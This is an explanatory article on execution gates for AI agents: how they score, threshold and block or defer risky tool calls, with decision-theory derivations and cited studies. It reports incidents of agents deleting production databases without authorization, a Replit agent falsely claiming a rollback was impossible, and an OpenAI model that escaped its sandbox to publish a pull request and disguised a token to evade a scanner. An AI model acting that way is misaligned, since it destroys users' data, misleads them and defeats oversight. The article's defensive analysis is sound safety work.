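# Execution gates: blocking, simulating, restricting or delaying an AI system's high-risk actions

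## What an execution gate is

An execution gate is a software component that stands between an AI system and whatever the system can act on, such as files, databases or bank accounts. The system proposes an action, and the gate determines what happens to it before it runs. Because the gate sits outside the model, the model's own assessment of the action can't override the gate's decision. The term is not yet standard. *KAIJU* (2026), a design for the software layer that runs an agent's actions, uses "execution gate", while other designs use "guard", "capability gate" or "runtime control" for much the same component.

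Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear old test records. The agent writes a command that deletes every record more than a year old, and it takes the database's address from the project's settings. The address may belong to the test copy. It may also belong to the production database, which holds the company's real customers, and nothing in the command shows which. A gate that intercepts the command can respond in any of these ways:

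| Response | What happens to the delete command |
|---|---|
| Run | It executes at once. |
| Hard block | It does not execute, whatever the agent does next. |
| Simulated mode | It executes on a copy of the database, within set limits, and the list of vanished records informs the decision about the real one. |
| Degraded mode | It does not execute. A simpler or less capable controller takes over, for instance a fixed clean-up script that can reach only the test copy. |
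| Restricted mode | It does not execute. The same agent carries on with fewer permissions, here read-only access, and can list the old records but delete none. |
| Slow review | It waits while a model reasons at greater length about the command, the settings and the session so far. |
| Human approval | It waits until the developer says yes or no. |

The right choice depends on where the address points, which nobody has checked yet. Most of the responses between "run" and "hard block" are ways to check this before the deletion takes effect.

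Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent hit a credentials problem while working in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system). It found an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad permissions, and made one call to the company's cloud provider. The call required no confirmation, and it deleted a storage volume that held both the production data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

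### Tool calls, scores and errors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use in a repeated cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a single proposed action, such as a shell command, a web request or a payment. The model writes the call as a tool name and a set of arguments, and separate software executes it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers offer, reports that for Anthropic's models the customer's own software executes the call and returns the result. An execution gate sits between the model's request and its execution. According to the survey, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI restricts individual tools at the interface through which customers reach its models, so a developer who wants a gate on those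 calls generally has to supply one.

In its general form a gate is a function

$$g(u, h, a) = r,$$

where $u$ is the task the user set, $h$ the history of the session, $a$ the proposed action and $r$ one of the responses in the table. The operator's policy is part of $g$ itself. Published gates differ in how many of these inputs they use, and the delete command shows what each is worth. From $a$ alone, a gate sees a deletion and an address. The present state of the environment, which belongs with the history, can reveal that the address is the production one. The task tells the gate that the user wanted a deletion at all. And the earlier steps expose accumulated risk, the kind that arises from a sequence of actions each of which looks harmless alone: Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the case of an agent that may read customer records and may send email,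 and does the one right after the other.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes one of the simplest possible gates, a fixed rule that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, but not the user's task, and returns "allow" or "reject". *Agentao* (2026) makes the policy an explicit input and adds a third outcome, a prompt to the user. The gate in *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) is a small language model that takes the task, the application domain, the prior steps and a note on the user's preferences, then chooses between executing, asking and refusing.

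Many gates reach their decision in two steps. They first assign the action a risk score $s$, a number or a category, and then compare it with one or more thresholds, the values at which the response changes. With two thresholds $t_1 < t_2$ a gate might work like this:

$$g(u,h,a)=\begin{cases}\text{run} & \text{if } s<t_1\\ \text{human approval} & \text{if } t_1\le s<t_2\\ \text{hard block} & \text{if } s\ge t_2\end{cases}$$

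If the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.9 and the delete command scores 0.6, the developer gets a question. If a check then shows that the address belongs to the test copy, the score might fall to 0.1, and the command would run.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it stops a harmless action, such as the deletion when the target was only the test copy. A false negative occurs when it lets a harmful action run, such as the deletion of the production data. The first delays the developer by some minutes, while the second may lose the company its customers' records, and where the thresholds belong depends on how those harms compare. A gate that can also respond with "ask" can make further errors. Chen and colleagues therefore count how often a guard asks about an action it should simply have run, and how often it runs an action it should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3, as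 the guard, asked needlessly in only 3.70% of cases, but it ran more than 57% of the actions that called for a question.

Gates also differ in what happens after they block an action. A stopping gate ends the episode, while a retry gate lets the agent try another action. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, for example, the agent receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and may plan again. Retrying is useful if the agent responds by checking the address, but much less useful if it responds to a blocked deletion by writing a script that performs the same deletion through a route the gate does not monitor.

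### Refusals, text filters, audits and release thresholds

Language models trained to decline harmful requests can still make unsafe tool calls, so this training does not make a separate gate redundant. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and again with tools, such as one that initiates wire transfers. It used 20 fixed rules to detect forbidden calls. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the model's standing instructions lowered the share from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but no model reached zero.

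The prompts with tools named the tools explicitly and the chat prompts did not, so some of the gap may come from wording. But other experiments have found the same pattern. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found models refusing in text while their tool calls carried out the forbidden action in the same interaction. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced this result, then tried to correct it by fine-tuning models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign ones. In this small pilot, the refusals sometimes carried over to tool calls, but the same training also reduced harmless tool use in Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal training therefore has some effect on actions, but the effect is uneven, and a developer cannot judge its size from a model's chat behaviour.

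Better refusal training would not solve the problem with the delete command, because the request itself is innocent. A developer is allowed to clear old test records, and a model that refused to do so would be useless. The danger lies in which system the address points to. Writing rules into the agent's instructions ("never modify production") helps more, but the model still has to follow them. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency* and found that teams typically relied on such prompt-based rules. Eight of the 35 named violations of these rules as a key risk.

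Like an execution gate, a text filter such as Llama Guard sits outside the acting model, but it classifies a chat's inputs and outputs against a fixed list of harms. A command to delete old rows contains nothing like hate speech or bomb-making instructions, and its wording is the same whichever database it runs on. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harmful step in an attack on an agent is often an ordinary action, such as reading a file or sending a message, that the situation makes unsafe. A gate therefore has to judge an action's effect in context, and the command's wording is only part of the evidence.

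An audit examines actions after they have run. It can find the cause of a loss and improve the rules for next time, and it may be enough when someone can still reverse the change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, lists both post-execution audits and approval before execution as common patterns in deployed systems. At PocketOS, even a perfect log would have recorded the deletion without preventing it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an approval can go stale, which is another reason to check an action at the moment of dispatch. The developer might approve the clean-up at noon, when the settings point at the test copy, and a colleague might change the settings at three. The clean-up would then delete the customers' records, and the log would list it as properly approved.

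A gate's thresholds differ from the capability thresholds that AI laboratories publish. Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability, in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattack, at which a laboratory requires stronger safeguards before it releases a model. The laboratory occasionally checks the model as a whole against them, whereas a gate applies its thresholds to each action while the system is in use. The two are nearly independent, because a model far below every capability threshold can wipe a production database, and a model above one may take only actions that no gate needs to stop.

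### Interlocks and the reference monitor

Engineers built gates long before there were language models. An interlock keeps a machine from acting while some condition is unmet, as when a microwave oven will not heat with its door open. Functional safety, the discipline concerned with automatic protection of this kind, has engineers identify the hazards, state how much risk each protective function must remove, and verify that it does so even when components fail. (Control engineering also supplies the ancestor of degraded mode, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one.)

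The closer ancestor comes from computer security. In the US Air Force, people with different security clearances had to share one computer, and any of them might be malicious. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) and his panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

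All three also apply to the coding agent. If the agent can edit the gate's configuration file, the gate is not tamper-proof. *KAIJU* addresses a version of this problem by splitting the gate's inputs among different parties. Policy sets which tools the agent may use, the source of the request sets the level of authority, and the tool's author declares the possible impact. No party, including the model, controls more than one input. If the gate covers the database tool but the agent can also reach the database through a shell, the gate is not always invoked.

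Current designs have trouble meeting the third requirement. Anderson faulted one operating system of his day because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. A gate built on a language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can test it exhaustively. *Reason Less, Verify More* comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement by using short, fixed rules and no model calls. However, if a rule crashes, the action goes ahead, which departs from usual practice in safety engineering. The gate is designed this way so that its own faults don't stop legitimate work.

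A reference monitor also checks less than an agent's gate must, because it establishes only whether the user may perform a type of access. The token at PocketOS permitted the deletion, but nobody had asked for that particular deletion. Qin and colleagues build their gate around this difference between permitted and requested actions. They use the term "authority confusion" for cases where an agent treats something it has read, such as a web page or a comment in a file, as sufficient grounds for an action. In their scheme, such material may inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise the action.

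### Why designers went beyond allow and block

When models only produced text, a person or a filter usually had time to catch a mistake before anyone acted on it. Errico names two properties of tool calls that remove this time. Many calls take effect immediately and permanently, and agents can make hundreds of them per minute, far more than a person can read.

Permanent actions can also look harmless. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to the database of a personal web project. The agent ran a command called "migrate diff", whose name suggests a harmless comparison, and passed it the production database as the "shadow" copy, which the tool wipes before use. This deleted all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. A gate that checked only for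 the word "delete" would have let the command through.

Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. A gate could therefore in principle leave almost all actions alone, but a gate that cannot pick out the few dangerous ones will interrupt a great many harmless ones to catch them.

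A gate that can only allow or block handles uncertain actions poorly, because it must treat each one as either safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues observe that a guard with a single "unsafe" label treats a write to a scratch file like a command that erases a home directory. If the guard blocks both, the agent cannot work. If it sends both to the user, the user learns to click "approve" without reading, which Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call approval fatigue. Errico gives the example of deleting database records, which looks dangerous in isolation but is exactly what a user wants after asking the agent to "clean up my test data". His specification therefore lets a gate modify an action, defer it or require further authorisation, as well as allow or deny it.

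Other designers have made similar lists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research systems and products, treats allow-or-deny as the minimal interface. It notes that administrators of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can choose among allowing, warning, requiring an extra authorisation step and denying. AIRGuard has seven responses, including inspection and a sandbox (an isolated environment that contains an action's effects). In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), reversible calls run through a buffer and irreversible ones go to a person by default.

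Adding these responses makes the gate larger and harder to test, contrary to what Anderson wanted. Someone has to specify when each response applies, and Huang and Zhou warn that a classification with too many grades becomes a maintenance burden. Intermediate responses also limit what the agent can do. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed often contained risk by reducing the autonomy that made their agents useful. Read-only access does this to the coding agent, which can then list old test records but not clear them.

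## What makes an action high-risk, and how it is scored

A risk score reduces several facts about an action to one number or category. For the delete command, these are how likely the address is to point at the production database, how large the loss would be if it does, how many people and systems depend on the data, whether the data can be recovered, and whether the developer asked for this deletion. Scoring is difficult mostly when some of these facts suggest high risk and others suggest low risk, since almost any method works when all five suggest the same level.

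### The components of risk

The probability of harm often depends on facts that the action does not contain. A gate might initially give the delete command a 10% probability of harm. One query for the database's name would move that close to 0% or 100%, so a quick check is often more useful than a more sophisticated estimate.

Severity is the size of the harm if it happens. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, starts from a request to shut down a computer at midnight. The command is the same in two versions, but in one the agent finds video-editing software running on the machine, and in the other it finds an intensive-care monitor. Some developers score severity on a numbered scale. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7 on Anthropic's scale for its coding agent, according to the Japanese trade outlet @IT.

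Scope is the number of systems or people that an action touches. Shang and colleagues divide it into scale, which is how many the action touches directly (one email recipient or every employee), and system dependency, which is how much else relies on what it touches (a personal draft or a template the whole company uses). The two can differ greatly, as at PocketOS, where the call touched a single storage volume that car rental firms across the country depended on.

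An action is reversible if its effects can be undone, which can depend on how the action is carried out. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes an example from Railway, the cloud provider that PocketOS used. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately and could not be undone. A gate that scored the action by its name would have given both deletions the same score. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

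Authorization depends on what the user asked for, and it comes in degrees. A request to "clear old test records" plainly covers deleting rows from the test copy, arguably covers compressing the tables afterwards, and does not cover editing the settings file. At PocketOS, even the token was meant for a different purpose. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created it to add and remove web domains.

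### Accidents in which the components come apart

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of Replit, a software-development platform. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told him that a rollback would not work, but it did, according to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduced.

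The deletion was therefore severe and expressly forbidden, but reversible. A gate based only on expected permanent loss might have allowed it because a rollback existed. That would have been a mistake, because the user had forbidden the action and spent some time believing that his data was gone. The agent's false statement about the rollback is also a reason for a gate to check in the system itself whether an action is reversible, rather than rely on the model that proposes it.

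PocketOS got its data back too. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of reaching the founder (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then the disruption had lasted about 30 hours. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, but its interface had shown the customer's backups as unavailable. Railway could reverse the deletion, but it looked permanent to the customer, and a recovery option does little to shorten an outage if the customer doesn't know about it.

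OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case. OpenAI was evaluating an internal model on a public benchmark and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's own instructions asked for a public pull request, a proposed change to shared code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed it, but other participants had already read it and built on it in several record-setting entries. The harm was slight, and the benchmark arguably benefited, but the release was unauthorized and closing the pull request could not reverse its effects.

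Authorized, irreversible actions are common and mostly legitimate. A customer who asks a company to erase her account wants the deletion to be permanent, and a gate that stops it for that reason produces a false positive. But authorization does not settle every case. In one of Shang and colleagues' scenarios, agents at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company. When the user approved the sharing in advance and then became unavailable, they sent the same data. Shang and colleagues treat this as a failure. The user had given permission, but the harm falls on customers who had not, so a gate that lets the user's consent cancel every other component would miss it.

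A weighted sum of the components handles these cases badly. An unrequested but easily reversed change and a requested but permanent deletion might both score 0.6, yet the gate should confirm that the user wants the change and verify the target of the deletion. Keeping the components separate is safer, at least until the gate has selected a response.

### Why irreversibility deserves its own weight

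Scoring the severity of a loss does not fully account for irreversibility, because an irreversible action also removes the chance to decide later with better information. Two economics papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, considered this problem in choices such as whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. An owner who leaves the land alone can learn more and still develop it later. A comparison between developing now and never developing leaves out the value of keeping that choice open, so it favours development too often, even for an owner with no aversion to risk. Economists call this missing amount the option value, or quasi-option value.

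The delete command has the same structure. Let $p$ be the probability that the address is the production one, $b$ the benefit of a correct clean-up, $L$ the loss if the production data goes, and $c$ the cost of checking the address first. If the check is reliable, the expected values are

$$V_{\text{run now}} = (1-p)\,b - pL, \qquad V_{\text{check first}} = (1-p)\,b - c.$$

Suppose that $p$ is one in a thousand, the clean-up is worth \$200, the production data is worth \$100,000, and the check takes \$5 of someone's time. Running now is worth \$99.80 on average, after subtracting the full expected loss of \$100. That is better than never running, but checking first is worth \$194.80. Comparing only running now with never running therefore leads to the wrong response, even though severity is fully counted.

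Now suppose the database keeps deleted rows for 48 hours and restoring them costs \$500. Running now is worth \$199.30, and the \$5 check is no longer worth making. The command is just as likely to hit the wrong database, but the developer can now correct the mistake after the deletion, provided somebody notices within the 48 hours. If the command runs on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the rows can no longer be restored.

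The main objection is that waiting can also have irreversible effects. In climate policy, delaying emissions cuts avoids investments that may prove unnecessary, but it also lets carbon dioxide build up, and removing it is difficult. An agent may face the same problem. If the old test records are filling a disk that the live system shares, a slow approval could cause the outage that the clean-up was meant to prevent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household robot that turns on a stove and is about to leave the kitchen. A gate that stopped the robot at the door would leave the stove on.

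If waiting causes a permanent loss $D$ with probability $q$, checking first is better only when $pL > c + qD$. The 1974 argument therefore supports delay when delay keeps the choice open and somebody uses the time to learn something. An approval queue does not meet the second condition if nobody checks the address.

### Four kinds of scorer

Designers have to turn these components into a score, but the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked reliable ways to assess their agents' risks or to tell whether their controls worked. Published scorers fall into four broad kinds.

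Fixed rules classify an action by its tool name and arguments, with reading as low-risk, writing as medium and deleting as high. They take almost no compute to run, and a developer can test them and explain every result. But they cover only the cases their author foresaw. A rule that matches "delete" flags the clean-up command whichever database it targets, and it misses "migrate diff".

A classifier trained on actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe can recognise a destructive command in a form that no rule lists, and a small classifier runs quickly. However, someone has to supply the labelled examples, and the classifier's accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the action being scored. It will probably underestimate the risk of deleting a production database named "test-final", because the name suggests a test database.

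A language model acting as a judge can read the user's task, the settings and the session history, and may infer from them that a "shadow" database gets wiped before use. It needs no training data, but it is slower and more expensive, and its verdicts can vary between runs. False statements in its input can also mislead it, such as a comment in the settings file that describes the production address as a test copy.

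The fourth kind estimates the probability of a future violation from the session so far. This can produce a warning before any single action looks dangerous, but only for harms that the designer's model of the session represents. (Predicting the effects of a single action is the business of simulated mode.)

### Accumulated risk

Suppose an office assistant finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace, and creates a public link to that workspace. Each step is routine office work, but together they publish an internal document. The harm occurs at the third step, but a gate that examines only that step has no record that the assistant just moved an internal file into the workspace.

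Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give this pattern the name in their title. (*Safety drift* has another meaning in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), where an agent refuses a request in words and later acts on it anyway.) Their monitor keeps a running state with three parts: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful capability it has used, and the reversibility of what it has done. The first two can only rise. An agent that has read a password stays in the "credentials" class for the rest of the session. Twelve ordered rules then turn the state into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Applied to the office assistant, the rules give:

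| Step | File classed as internal | File classed as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Find and read the file | Safe | Mild |
| Move it to the workspace | Mild | Mild |
| Create the public link | Mild | Violated |

The last row holds only if the monitor treats the link as an irreversible use of the network. If it treats the link as reversible, because the agent could delete it, the level for the sensitive file reaches only "critical". The file's classification matters even more, because an internal document can become public without the level ever rising above "mild". Tracking earlier steps therefore helps only if somebody has classified the data properly.

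To predict violations, Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of them to count how often each level led to each other level at the next step. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. If $P$ is the table of these transition probabilities, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is

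$$\Pr(\text{violated within } h \text{ steps} \mid i) = [P^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}.$$

An agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at "mild" and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore $0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07$, or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46.3%. This is an average, and the risk varies widely between tasks. The five-step chance from "mild" is 85.1% in research and communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging it stays below 5% from every level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each category of task and intervenes when the predicted probability passes a threshold.

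On the 72 remaining runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without, Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with a keyword rule and with Claude Haiku as a judge:

| Scorer | Violating runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Judge, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Judge, with three recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
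| Markov monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

The monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. Showing the judge three recent steps raised its false positives more than its detections, so more history does not by itself make a judge more accurate.

The monitor's lead is less impressive than it looks because the task category alone almost determines the outcome in this data. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without examining any actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%), nearly the same as the monitor's results. The labeling also favors the monitor, because the labels come mostly from the same kind of tool-level rules that it uses. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge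 that these rules cannot detect whether an agent removed the private details before it sent an email.

The low figure for technical tasks isn't reassuring about the delete command either, because under the twelve rules only a network action can count as a violation. An agent that wiped the production records through a local shell would reach "elevated", or "critical" if it had read a password first. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, read a token and then called the provider over the network. Reading the token would have raised its level to at least "elevated" before it sent the deletion, and a gate could have asked the developer a question at that point.

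ProbGuard, by Wang and colleagues, works on a similar principle, but experts define the states for each domain. For the stove, each state is a combination of three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether too much time has passed. ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs and adds one to the count of each possible move, so that rare moves do not get a probability of zero. From these counts, it calculates the probability $P_{\text{safe}}$ that the agent will never reach the unsafe state. It intervenes when $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a higher $\theta$ makes it stricter.

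In simulated household tasks, an unmonitored GPT-4o-mini agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of tasks. Halting the agent at $\theta = 0.9$ reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.60%, but completion fell to 10.42%. At $\theta = 0.5$ the figures were 21.35% and 41.14%, so completion fell by nearly as many percentage points as unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead of halting it. At $\theta = 0.9$ this gave 14.07% unsafe behaviour and 47.74% completion, a much better trade-off, although an agent can ignore a warning.

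Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, with seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning, though in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at $\theta = 0.7$, but that figure shows little because at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Each model was built from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that formally guaranteeing a household model's probabilities are accurate to within ten percentage points would take at least 530 runs.

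OpenAI adopted sequence monitoring after an incident in which the same long-running model that opened the pull request tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an authentication token. The model then disguised the token and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it so that the user can decide whether the work should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but it published no rate. It judged all the misses to be of low severity. One was a command to kill every process the model could reach on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a gate has to score a command before its outcome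 is known.

### Whether agents notice the risk themselves

The acting model's own assessment may be an easy source for the score, because the model already has the task and the history in its context. AURA-Eval tests how good that assessment is. Shang and colleagues took 157 recorded agent sessions in which an ordinary request led to a risk, and cut each one off where the risk first appears. In 54 cases they made a second cut just before the step that would cause the harm. The model under test writes the next thought and action from the cut. In a smart-home example, the early cut tests whether the agent identifies that some devices are unsafe to switch off. The late cut tests whether it leaves the refrigerator and the security camera on once it has the list of devices. Varying the severity, scope, reversibility and other conditions produced 1,249 test items. Three language models judged the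 responses of 20 models by majority vote.

Frontier models acted unsafely on 5.4% to 7.4% of items when the agent could fulfil the request safely. The rate rose to between 26.8% and 40.0% when every way of fulfilling the request would cause the harm, so that the agent had to ask, refuse or propose something else. For general open-weight models, it rose from 12.0–21.5% to 57.9–82.6%. In the most common failure, the model carried out the request without mentioning any risk in its reasoning. Identifying the risk helped but did not guarantee a safe action, and Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the likely consequences. These percentages include some measurement error. In validation, a larger panel of five models matched human labels of action safety in 78.6% of cases, and the panel of three was slightly less accurate overall.

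Removing a chance to intercept the action, for example by replacing a confirmation prompt with automatic execution, had the largest effect. Of 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 became unsafe. The agents in those 45 cases did not become careful enough to make up for the missing check. Some may have behaved exactly as before, since a risky proposal that was harmless when a person had to confirm it becomes dangerous when it is executed automatically.

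## Where the thresholds should lie

The designer of a gate that scores actions must choose the thresholds at which it switches from running actions to blocking them. Derner (2026) notes in *CATWAY* that earlier gates for language-model robots use thresholds set or tuned by hand. If the score is a probability of harm, the designer can instead calculate the right thresholds from how bad each possible mistake would be, using a few lines of algebra.

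### Deriving thresholds from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, $L$ the loss if a harmful action runs, and $B$ the benefit lost if the gate blocks a harmless one. The gate can also defer to a reviewer, either a person or a slower model, at a cost $c$. Assume for now that the reviewer is perfect, approving every harmless action and rejecting every harmful one. The expected costs of the three responses are

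$$\text{run: } pL, \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)B, \qquad \text{defer: } c.$$

The gate should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. Running the action has a lower expected loss than deferring when $p < c/L$, and blocking has a lower expected loss than deferring when $p > 1 - c/B$. The gate should defer when $p$ lies between these values.

With invented values of $L=100$, $B=10$ and $c=1$, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.90. If the delete command has a 5% chance of hitting the production database, the expected loss is 5 from running it, 9.5 from blocking it and 1 from asking. Without a reviewer, the gate can only run or block the command, and the single threshold is $B/(L+B)$, or 0.091. Such a gate would run the command at 5%, and even at 9%, because blocking a harmless clean-up has the larger expected loss at those probabilities.

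Deferral is worth having only if there is room between the two thresholds, which requires $c/L < 1 - c/B$, or

$$c < \frac{LB}{L+B}.$$

With these values the limit is 9.09. As $c$ approaches it, the thresholds move towards each other and meet at 0.091.

With a perfect reviewer, the lower threshold depends only on $c$ and $L$, and the upper one only on $c$ and $B$. Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore affects only when the gate may let an action run without a check. In the earlier example, where the production data was worth \$100,000, the clean-up \$200 and a check \$5, the thresholds are 0.00005 and 0.975. If the data is really worth \$1 million, the lower threshold falls from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000 and the upper one doesn't change. In both cases, the gate should check a command with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

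### When the reviewer misses things

Real reviewers approve some harmful actions. Let $m$ be the share they miss, and assume that they make no other error. Deferring now costs $c + pmL$, because some of the harm gets through, and the rule becomes

$$\text{run if } p < \frac{c}{(1-m)L}, \qquad \text{block if } p > \frac{B-c}{mL+B}.$$

With the same invented costs, the thresholds for four cases are:

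| Reviewer catches | Run below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of harmful actions | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| 89% | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| 13.6% | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| No reviewer | 0.091 | 0.091 |

(The rates of 89% and 13.6% come from a study of people approving agents' actions, which the section on human approval takes up.)

With the poor reviewer, there is almost no case for deferring. Each deferral adds a loss of 1 and averts a share $1-m$ of the expected loss from harm. At a 5% probability of harm, that expected loss is 5, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% averts 0.68 of it, so running the action without asking is better. At 20%, the same reviewer averts 2.72, which is more than the loss from asking, but so much harm still gets through that blocking is better. Asking is the best option only in a narrow band around 9.1%, where running and blocking have about the same expected loss, and even there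 it reduces the total expected loss by at most 0.24. At the same point, asking the reviewer who catches 89% reduces it by 7.1.

Deferring is never worthwhile when the catch rate is below $c(L+B)/(LB)$, or 11% with these values. This minimum falls when the question is easier to answer, which is a reason to show the developer, for instance, the database's name next to the command.

The formulas treat the miss rate $m$ as fixed, but approval fatigue probably raises it when a lower run threshold means more questions for the developer. If $m$ is measured at ten questions a day and the thresholds then produce two hundred, the developer will probably miss more than the formulas assume. The thresholds and $m$ therefore have to be found together, by measuring $m$ again at the new volume of questions.

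### Chow, Horvitz and Yao

Most of this algebra predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied systems that classify patterns and may decline to classify a doubtful one. The optimal rule is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. For a gate, this corresponds to the case $L=B$, in which the thresholds lie symmetrically at $c/L$ and $1-c/L$.

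Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated directly from how often the system declines at each threshold. Suppose that lowering a gate's run threshold from 0.02 to 0.01 sends another 200 of every 10,000 actions to review. Each has a 1% to 2% probability of harm, so the operator can calculate, without labelling any actions, that about two to four of them are harmful. This works only if the probabilities are right. Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, points out that Chow assumed all classes and probabilities were known beforehand. When the probabilities are estimated, the rule may no longer be optimal.

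Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the same reasoning to software that acts for a user. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option's expected utility changes linearly with that probability, and the thresholds lie where the option with the highest expected utility changes.

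How bad each outcome is in this scheme depends on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, so the threshold for acting rises. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. Horvitz also timed how long people read a message before they opened the calendar, and delayed LookOut's offers to match. In the notation above, $c$ depends on the timing of the question as well as its content. But LookOut's worst mistake was opening an unnecessary window, so the paper offers little guidance on irreversible losses.

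The general form comes from Yao's theory of three-way decisions (2010), which sorts cases into acceptance, rejection and deferral. According to Yao's own summary, *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, the two thresholds represent a tolerance for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection, and the costs of the three decisions determine them. Each response has one cost for a harmless action and another for a harmful one. Write these as $r_0, r_1$ for running, $d_0, d_1$ for deferring and $b_0, b_1$ for blocking. In terms of the probability of harm, Yao's rule is

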